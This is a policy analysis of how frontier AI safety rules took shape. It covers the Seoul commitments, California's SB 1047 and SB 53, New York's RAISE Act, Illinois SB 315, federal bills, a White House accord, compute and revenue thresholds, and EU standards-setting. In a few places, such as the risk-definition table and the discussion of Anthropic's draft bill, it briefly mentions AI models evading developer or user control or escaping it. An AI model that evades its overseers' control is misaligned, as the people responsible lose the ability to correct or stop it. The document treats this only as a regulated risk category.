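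Days later, at an international AI summit in Seoul, other developers made similar promises. Signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twenty companies have signed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The report suggests that governments negotiated the text with the companies in the weeks before the Seoul summit.

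Twenty companies had thus promised to follow a practice that three had started, with no penalty for breaking the promise. Only twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, so many of the signatories had apparently not kept their promise, which is a fair argument for a law.

### From SB 1047 to SB 315

In 2024, California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. It also required outside audits and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power.

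OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and got several, including the removal of a proposed new state agency. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts to advise on what a law should contain.

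The experts reported in June 2025, the same month New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In July Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law, written for legislators at any level of government. In September Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed RAISE in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

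All of these texts, including the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal, call on developers to publish a safety framework and assess their models' risks. The leading companies already did both. The other provisions varied more:

| Provision | Seoul commitments (voluntary) | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Anthropic's proposal | SB 53 | RAISE, final version | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents to the state | No | Within 72 hours | No | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
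| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside evaluation | Optional | Required | No | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used any | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used any | Required |
| Ability to shut a model down | No | Required | No | No | No | No |

Early versions of RAISE required outside evaluation, but CSIS reports that the provision met fierce opposition and was dropped before signing. California legislators added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Illinois kept it in SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster, in its July 2026 note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

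The duty not to deploy a dangerous model did not become law in California or New York. The companies that signed in Seoul had promised to hold back a model whose risks they could not control. SB 1047 and RAISE, as the New York legislature first passed it, would have turned a version of that promise into law, but the veto ended the California provision and Hochul's changes removed the New York one. Several companies had opposed a legal version of the duty they accepted voluntarily. They had a reason, since a voluntary promise leaves the company to judge which risks are too high, while a legal duty lets a court decide after something has gone wrong. But it is hard for anyone else to enforce a duty that only the company can interpret.

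### Why the milder bills passed

CSIS concludes that the strictest bills failed to gain traction while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The record supports this, though it contains only a handful of bills and Illinois is a partial exception. However, SB 1047 and the stricter version of RAISE did pass their legislatures, before California's governor vetoed the first and New York's governor softened the second. The companies therefore only had to persuade the governors, rather than most legislators, that the bills were too strict.

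A bill that mirrors existing practice could pass because companies lobbied for nothing stronger, or because the practice shows that the rule is affordable, which is what early compliance signals in Denicolò's model. A legislator who sees several competing developers publish safety frameworks can reasonably conclude that developers can afford a duty to publish one.

California and New York both dropped mandatory outside evaluation from their bills, even though Anthropic and OpenAI already let a federal testing centre evaluate their models voluntarily. This favours the lobbying explanation, because outside evaluation was clearly feasible for those two companies. However, their experience doesn't prove that there were enough qualified evaluators for every large company.

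CSIS prefers a third explanation, which it calls "coevolution". Between late 2023 and 2025, the same few companies, academics and campaign groups worked on most of the texts and carried ideas from one to another. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and, soon after the veto, began chairing a working group on the EU's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped write both the California expert report and part of the EU code. State legislators coordinated with one another, and some of the campaign groups shared the same funders.

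Company policies and government rules developed together, so it is difficult to say who wrote what, but the order of events is clear for some provisions. The published safety framework started with a company. The computing threshold in most state bills came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued about six weeks after Anthropic's first policy. From late 2025, states could also copy an existing state law, SB 53. New York's final text and a pending Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, both adopted its test for which developers to cover.

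Other evidence also counts against the idea that Anthropic simply wrote California's law. Anthropic credited the governor's expert group with the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53, and the group's report came out before the company's proposal. Unlike the proposal, the law requires developers to report incidents, describe how they protect their models from theft, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The last requirement may have influenced Anthropic's own policy. SB 53's duties began in January 2026, and the policy Anthropic published the following month requires it to report on internal models that pose significant extra risks.

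The companies' influence is easier to see in what the laws leave out. In both California and New York, earlier drafts of the bill included the audit duty, but the final law does not. Those drafts may have gone further than the sponsors expected to pass, because sponsors sometimes include a demanding clause to have something to concede.

### What SB 53 binds a company to

SB 53 specifies which subjects a large frontier developer's framework must cover, including how the developer sets risk thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself, and the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation if it does not follow its framework. The first companies supplied the format, but each competitor decides the content of its own framework, much as makers of retinal software do under the FDA's special controls.

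A law that requires AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks creates more legal risk for a company that makes specific promises than for one that makes vague ones, so a cautious lawyer will advise a company to promise less. In an invented example, two developers, Birch and Cedar, publish frameworks on the same day. Birch promises that outside experts will test every new model for help with biological weapons, and that it will hold back any model that fails. Cedar promises to "assess biological risks using methods appropriate to the model". A year later, both release a model after two days of internal testing. Birch has broken the law and Cedar probably has not, although the public faces the same danger from either model.

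Anthropic dealt with this by keeping two documents. It released its compliance plan, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. It describes the other document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as its voluntary view of best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what the law requires. The separation is sensible because it lets a company set goals it would not want to be fined for missing. It also means that the more ambitious document is easier for the company to rewrite.

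A company can still change the framework the law requires, but if it makes a material revision, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Anthropic says the law ensures that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". A company can still abandon them publicly if it accepts any damage to its reputation. The law creates a real new duty for rivals that had no framework, while for companies that already had one, it mainly adds a penalty for not following it.

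### Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Earlier versions had committed it to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did, and not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from the measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

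The gap between the two parts is small for today's risks and large for future ones. For models that could help people with a basic science education make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own industry recommendations. The most advanced threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. There the policy recommends that a developer make a strong argument that

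- even attackers backed by the most powerful states could not steal the model or use it to cause a catastrophe;
- the developer's own staff, including its chief executive, could not misuse it that way either;
- the model itself is unlikely to cause one.

Anthropic's own plan for that threshold consists of ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work, deeper testing and a published report that an outside expert has reviewed. These measures may be enough, but the company no longer promises to wait until they are.

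Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI had already made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

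The new version also adds some duties. Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it defends a decision partly by arguing that competitors' models pose similar risks, it must describe what it knows about those models, and its board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve the report. About once a year, an outside reviewer will check whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. A full outside review of the risk analysis is required only for the most capable models, and only if the public version of the report leaves out important information. Anthropic selects the reviewers, who publish their findings and may not have a financial interest in the company.

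An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in response to its competitors:

| What Anthropic has strong evidence of | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can |
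| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay when several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic called this situation likely, so the omission is deliberate. Anthropic used to set a standard that others could copy, but under the appendix, part of its own standard depends on what its competitors do.

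Sceptics can point out that Anthropic loosened one of its most important safety practices soon after asking for those practices to become law. But the change also supports Anthropic's original argument that competition would wear down voluntary safety work. SB 53 required its rivals to publish frameworks, which costs little, but not to adopt the expensive safeguards, such as protection against the best-equipped spies. Adopting those safeguards alone therefore remained just as expensive.

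### The bills in Congress

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, which took up the provisions that had divided the states. DLA Piper's *US Federal* lists mandatory third-party audits and civil penalties, and Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* adds incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a three-year override of state laws on model development. The audit and transparency duties would also lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

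Less than three months earlier, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes, the White House had told Congress not to create a new federal body to make AI rules. The draft instead gave that job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that already tests models for companies that submit them voluntarily. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version of the draft in July as the FRONTIER Act.

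Six days after the June draft appeared, Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, and asked for mandatory independent testing of the most powerful models, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). This went further than its July 2025 proposal, which had not mentioned outside testing. By the time of the 2026 request, Illinois was also close to requiring audits.

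On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Under the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) describes it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Developers could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result, and the evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

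To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend a model. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, replacing much of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

Safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's draft bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects their main objections. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, argued that because evaluators could certify themselves, they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the bill would require the court to weigh the harm of a blocking order to the developer and its users,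 but not the harm of leaving the model in use. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, and with state laws preempted, only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape control or automate AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

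Anthropic's draft is stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because it makes outside evaluation compulsory, but it is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which requires evaluators to hold a licence. Calvin thought the draft would probably leave courts with less power to stop a dangerous model than they have under existing law. Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would override the state laws.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that regulators "should have the ability to update rules as needed". Yet a year later, its own draft did not give the Commerce Department that power over the most important questions, what counts as a competent evaluator and what counts as a safe model. Salop and Scheffman's theory does not explain this well, because weak evaluators and a cautious court would lower costs for every frontier developer, including Anthropic's rivals.

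The writer Zvi Mowshowitz offered a simpler explanation, that Anthropic feared government enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. Anthropic had some reason for this fear, because in June the federal government had barred people who are not US citizens from using two of its models, Mythos and Fable. A company in that position may sincerely want safety rules but not trust the officials who would enforce them.

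Neither text had become law by early December 2026. People who spoke to Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) said the rival Senate bill, from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, had the best chance of passing before 2027.

### The White House accord

While Congress debated, the White House returned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models' risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

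The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets it out:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan for technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring "minimum internal standards" for the safeguards into effect, and try to convene the board committee that will review compliance |

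The January deadline could matter most to competitors, because legislators could copy a published minimum into a later law. The companies agreed to have "internal" standards, which most naturally means that each writes its own, as they do under SB 53. The White House timetable does not mention a common text being drafted by the companies or by the administration's AI task force. The six companies will have hired auditors before any federal law requires it, which makes them early compliant firms for an audit rule that Congress is still debating. Legislators may learn what an AI audit normally covers from the contracts the companies sign this month.

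The accord leaves those contracts almost entirely to the companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not say who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule that required accreditation, but the accord does omit these details. The timetable also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

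An auditor who uses a company's own standards can check whether the company followed them, but would need a standard written by someone else to judge whether those standards were strict enough.

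## Which companies and which risks the AI laws cover

Under the state laws, a developer writes its own safety framework, but the legislature decides which developers need one and which dangers it must address. California, New York and Illinois use the same two tests for companies. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer", which has heavier duties, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

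### What the two numbers measure

An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each managing 400 trillion operations a second in practice, would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 counts operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which adjust the trained model.

A developer can work out how much computation training will take before it starts, and models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. But a test based on computation doesn't measure capability directly, and better algorithms and data produce the same capability with less computation. A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation, and the small model can come close to the large one's capability with much less computation.

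The test also does not count the computation a model uses while answering. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that repeated sampling and longer reasoning can add ability without extra training. The newest model also does not always have the most training computation. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train the older GPT-4.5.

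The revenue test is a rough measure of whether a company can afford the duties. It includes the revenue of affiliates, so a large group cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But it does not count money from investors. A start-up that has raised $3 billion and has $40 million in annual revenue is not a large frontier developer, even if it trains one of the biggest models.

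### Where 10^26 came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations appeared in July 2023 in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper on how to regulate the most capable models. Of the 24 people who wrote it, several were from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one was from Microsoft and one was from Cohere's research lab. None was from Anthropic. *Frontier AI Regulation* offered 10^26 only as an example of a line above which a model might be dangerous, and separately as a possible cutoff below which all models would be exempt, to avoid overburdening small and academic developers. It estimated that a training run of that size would cost close to $100 million or more in computing alone.

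President Biden's executive order followed in October. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" until the Commerce Department set a better test (Federal Register, 2023). The order's drafters may have taken the number from the white paper, or they could have reached it independently. It is the first power of ten above the computation used to train GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

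The link between the order and state law is clearer, since SB 53 repeats the order's wording on integer or floating-point operations exactly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so its temporary federal threshold now remains mainly in state law.

Laboratory staff therefore helped shape the threshold, but it was not any company's existing practice. Anthropic's first policy sorted models by what they could do, not by how much computation they had used. The threshold also put the duties on the authors' own employers, whose next models were the most likely to cross it. One of the 24, Sara Hooker of Cohere's lab, later became a prominent critic of such thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her view that they are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

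Anderljung and colleagues foresaw that a fixed number would become outdated as algorithms improved. They suggested a formula that would lower it over time, but no state adopted one.

### How the second test became $500 million

The second test changed more often than the first. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. New York's first version of RAISE covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). That version also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. Both bills based coverage on spending, so they would have covered the start-up with $3 billion from investors.

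SB 53 used revenue instead, at first with a threshold of $100 million. The bill's author, Senator Wiener, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that he wanted to reach only "well-resourced AI companies at the frontier". The committee's final analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase to $500 million among the changes made to satisfy opponents. New York then copied California's test.

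The increase helped companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which were all well above both limits. If the leading companies had wanted the law to burden smaller rivals, this amendment worked against that aim.

The same round of amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers. Instead, California's Department of Technology will send recommendations to the legislature every year, the first by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether outsiders can verify a test for who is covered. The current test is hard to verify because developers rarely publish how much computation they used.

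### The EU's lower line

The EU's AI Act sets its line at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and has no revenue test. A model above the line is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. The European Commission can also designate a model below the line. It may consider the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results and its reach, for example whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models.

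The EU test is harder to evade and less predictable because a small European developer below 10^25 can still become subject to the rules if its product sells well. An American developer below 10^26 can be sure of its status until a legislature changes the law.

### Who is inside

Epoch AI has published estimates for individual models up to about mid-2025. The table gives the largest estimate for each developer and what it implies under each law. The EU column applies only to models on the EU market.

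| Developer | Largest estimate, in operations | Large frontier developer in the US states? | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) | Yes, since the revenue of its owner, SpaceX, counts | Yes |
| Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4) | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) | Almost certainly, through newer models | Yes |
| Google | 5 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | Almost certainly, through newer models | Yes |
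| Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth, unfinished) | Very probably, through newer models | Yes |
| Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) | Not on this evidence | Yes |
| Zhipu (GLM models) | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) | Not on this evidence | Yes |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | 7.9 × 10^24 (Qwen-2.5 72B) | Not on this evidence | Uncertain |
| DeepSeek | 1 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-v2) | Not on this evidence | Uncertain |
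| Cohere | No model listed | Not on this evidence | Probably not |

The figures for xAI and Meta rest on fairly detailed information, but Epoch AI calls its number for Claude Opus 4 speculative. It inferred some of the others, including GPT-4.5, from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. GPT-4.5 could therefore have been above or below 10^26. Another 22 models may or may not have passed 10^25.

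The estimates are also more than a year old. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 to February 2025 and expects about 30 by the start of 2027, if the trend has held. The leading American companies will account for many of these models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The law firm McDonald Hopkins, in *Big tech, meet big oversight* (2026), expects the Illinois law to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

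Mistral and Cohere may since have crossed a threshold, as may the Chinese developers. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, which suggests Chinese companies are short of computing power. But a cluster far smaller than the largest can still reach 10^26 operations in a few months. If Alibaba trained a model at that scale, it would qualify as a large frontier developer, because its revenue is many times $500 million.

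Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download, so American companies can run the models themselves. Under New York's amended law, companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If the Chinese developer is below the threshold of 10^26 training operations, neither it nor its American host has any duty under the state laws, however capable the model is.

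### Which risks count

The three dangers at the centre of the state laws also come from the 2023 white paper, which appeared two months before Anthropic's first policy. The companies' policies took up the same subjects, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. The details changed on the way into law:

| Risk | White paper, July 2023 | Biden order, October 2023 | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
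| Mass-casualty weapons | Biological and chemical | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear | The same four, if the model gives expert-level help |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Evading human control | Testing for self-replication | Evading the control of the developer or user |
| Persuasive disinformation | Yes | Not by name | No |
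| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting alone | No | No | Yes |

The condition on cyberattacks leaves a large gap. If a criminal directs a model through each step of breaking into a power grid, a human is supervising the model, so the attack falls outside that part of the definition.

California's committee justified the short list of risks using the idea of marginal risk, which it took from the governor's expert group: the law should address dangers beyond those of earlier technology, such as search engines. For the same reason, SB 53 excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere. In its analysis, the committee describes deepfakes, bias and privacy violations as harms that have already occurred, but none of them counts as a catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice also covers harmful manipulation and asks developers to consider other risks to society.

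The narrow list of risks suits companies that were already testing for weapons, hacking and loss of control, because they need few new tests. A competitor that had focused on preventing fraud or bias has to start testing for these risks. The list also means that no developer has to report publicly on the harms its products are most likely to cause now.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. New York adopted California's definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois version "virtually identical" to both.

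The figures determine which risks a developer has to plan for, but they do not make it liable for such a disaster. Suppose a model acting alone could extort $2 million from each of 400 hospitals. The total would be $800 million, so the developer could leave that risk out of its framework unless the attack also endangered more than 50 patients.

The committee's analysis does not attribute the figures to any company or campaign group. It also does not list them among the concessions to opponents, though one concession excluded falls in share prices from what counts towards the billion. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill, which appeared a year later, uses the same two figures to decide when a court may block a model, so in this case at least, the company seems to have copied the law.

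### Small developers and Newsom's objection

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for leaving out smaller, specialised models. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations made the same argument against SB 53. They asked legislators to regulate models by risk rather than by the developer's size, and cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. Newsom's own expert group had cautioned against tests based on company size for the same reason. It had also worried that such tests would catch large companies in other industries that were only trying out AI. The 10^26 test largely addresses that concern, since few companies would use that much computing power on an experiment.

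Anthropic, by contrast, supported exempting smaller companies in its letter to the committee, because they were less likely to build powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The legislature accepted part of Newsom's argument, writing into SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that California might then need another law.

A company that wants to raise its rivals' costs would benefit from a rule that covers small developers, because fixed costs burden them most. The trade associations, whose members include some of the largest technology companies, came closer to asking for that than Anthropic did. But they may only have wanted a weaker bill, since insisting that a law cover everyone or nobody is also a good way to stop it. Anthropic gave up little by supporting the exemption for small developers, because its closest competitors are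 all covered.

The revenue exemption probably has little effect on competition so far. A company needs it only if it can pay for a training run above 10^26 operations but sells less than $500 million a year, and few companies do. Those companies must still publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents, so in California their duties increase fairly little when they reach $500 million. The increase will be larger in Illinois from 2028, when audits begin for large developers only. The federal FRONTIER Act would also scale duties by size, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

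The revenue exemption will matter more as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 training operations by 2030, and the exemption will spare many of their developers the heavier duties. Better algorithms will also allow more dangerous models to be trained below 10^26, so a fixed threshold will cover more models each year and still miss more of the dangerous ones.

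Newsom's objection was a better argument for adding a second rule than for a veto, because exempting the largest models does not address the risks from small ones. Biden's order already had such a rule, which set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than for other models. SB 53 adopted the order's general threshold but not this lower one. It also defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, so most specialised biology models fall outside the law at any size.

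A biological threshold of 10^23 operations would cover the models Newsom was worried about, but it would also put the duties on the developers that the size tests were meant to protect. At the white paper's 2023 prices, that much computing cost roughly $100,000, which a university laboratory or a small biotech company can afford.

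## European AI standards and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, relies on shared documents to spell out its broad requirements, whereas the US state laws leave the details to each developer. Companies help write these documents. They are technical standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and a code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

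### From the law to the standard

The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. For example, a provider must reduce the risks to people's health, safety and rights until the remaining risk is "acceptable", but the Act gives no figure or test for what counts as acceptable. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three official European standards organisations, are writing the detailed standards through JTC 21, a joint committee on AI they set up in 2021. The Commission asked them in May 2023 for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and revised the request in 2025.

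| Step | Who decides | How companies take part |
|---|---|---|
| The law sets broad requirements | European Parliament and member states | Lobbying |
| The Commission requests standards | The Commission, then the national standards bodies, which accept or refuse | Consultation |
| JTC 21 writes the drafts | Working groups, by consensus | Employees join the groups and submit text |
| Public enquiry and formal vote | National standards bodies | Employees sit on the national committees that agree each country's position |
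| Review and citation in the Official Journal | The Commission | No formal role |
| Objection after citation | The Commission, if Parliament or a member state objects | No formal role |

The European Commission can refuse to cite a standard but cannot rewrite its technical content. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the EU's ombudsman, it explained how it tries to avoid refusals. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against a checklist that included whether tests were reproducible and whether requirements left room for arbitrary choices. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

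### What a company must show if it ignores the standard

A company that follows a cited standard gets the presumption of conformity. The European Commission says this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must then prove that the system does not meet the law. A company that uses its own method must show that the method satisfies the Act.

Suppose two companies, Elm and Fir, sell software that ranks job applicants, and the EU has cited a data quality standard in its Official Journal. Elm follows the standard, while Fir checks its data in a way it considers better. If an authority doubts Elm's data, the authority has to explain why following the standard was not enough, whereas Fir would have to explain how its own method meets each requirement, without an agreed standard to point to. Even if Fir's method is better, Fir needs more legal expertise than Elm to defend it.

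Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance whether or not they follow a standard. But a provider of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do so only if it has fully applied the cited standards. Otherwise, an outside body must assess the system.

The standards are more flexible about results. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the accuracy standard specifies metrics and methods but not how accurate a system must be to be sold. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, accepts that standards may be unable to fix a threshold for every system, but says they should set clear criteria for choosing one. A competitor can therefore keep its own design, as it can under the FDA's special controls, but it must produce the same kinds of evidence as everyone else.

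### How a company's policy enters a draft

A working group often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in the work for a long time, said that "those who already have a policy can set the frame." He explained that companies then submit their internal policies, because the closer the standard is to a company's policy, the more easily that company can comply.

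Text written by companies can also enter European standards through international ones. CEN and CENELEC have agreements with the international bodies ISO and the IEC to prefer an international standard if it meets European needs. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 were highly similar to ISO/IEC ones. Of the seven ISO/IEC standards with a named editor, six had an editor from a company, which was Microsoft in two cases. A company that took part early in the international work could therefore help write the text that JTC 21 started from.

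It is hard to establish how much company wording survives in the finished standards. Outsiders can compare a published safety framework with SB 53, but they cannot compare a company's submission with the finished clause of a European standard, because CEN and CENELEC do not allow working documents to circulate outside the bodies involved. Shrishak's account is plausible and comes from experience, but it describes companies' opportunity to influence the standards without measuring how much influence they had.

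### Who takes part in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and participants may not reveal who else attends. Corporate Europe Observatory tried to reconstruct the list. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others whom posts or conference biographies clearly described as involved. It found 143 people:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
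| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55% of the 143 people Corporate Europe Observatory counted. The count relies on what people wrote about themselves, and the organisation could not confirm every membership. It was also incomplete, since the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 and all 143 people were among them, the true share of companies and consultancies could be between 39% and 68%, depending on who the other 57 were.

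The Commission acknowledged in that response that industry still made up the majority, which it called "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later it told the ombudsman that a questionnaire launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The committee may have changed, or the two counts may have treated consultants differently. Counting consultants as independent instead of as industry would cut industry's share in the 2024 figures from 55% to 38%. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot check.

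Headcounts are also a poor measure of who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that at most five people write the standards. A company with offices in several countries can join several national committees, and one expert recalled that people from seven countries made the same point and turned out to have the same manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Being able to pay people to attend matters a good deal, as it does in the mobile standards committees.

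Some arrangements counterbalance companies' influence. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee agreed. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are probably the most important of the requested standards. The EU also funds four organisations, none of which has a vote, to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. The consumer group receives about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, and these sums cover all their standards work, not only AI.

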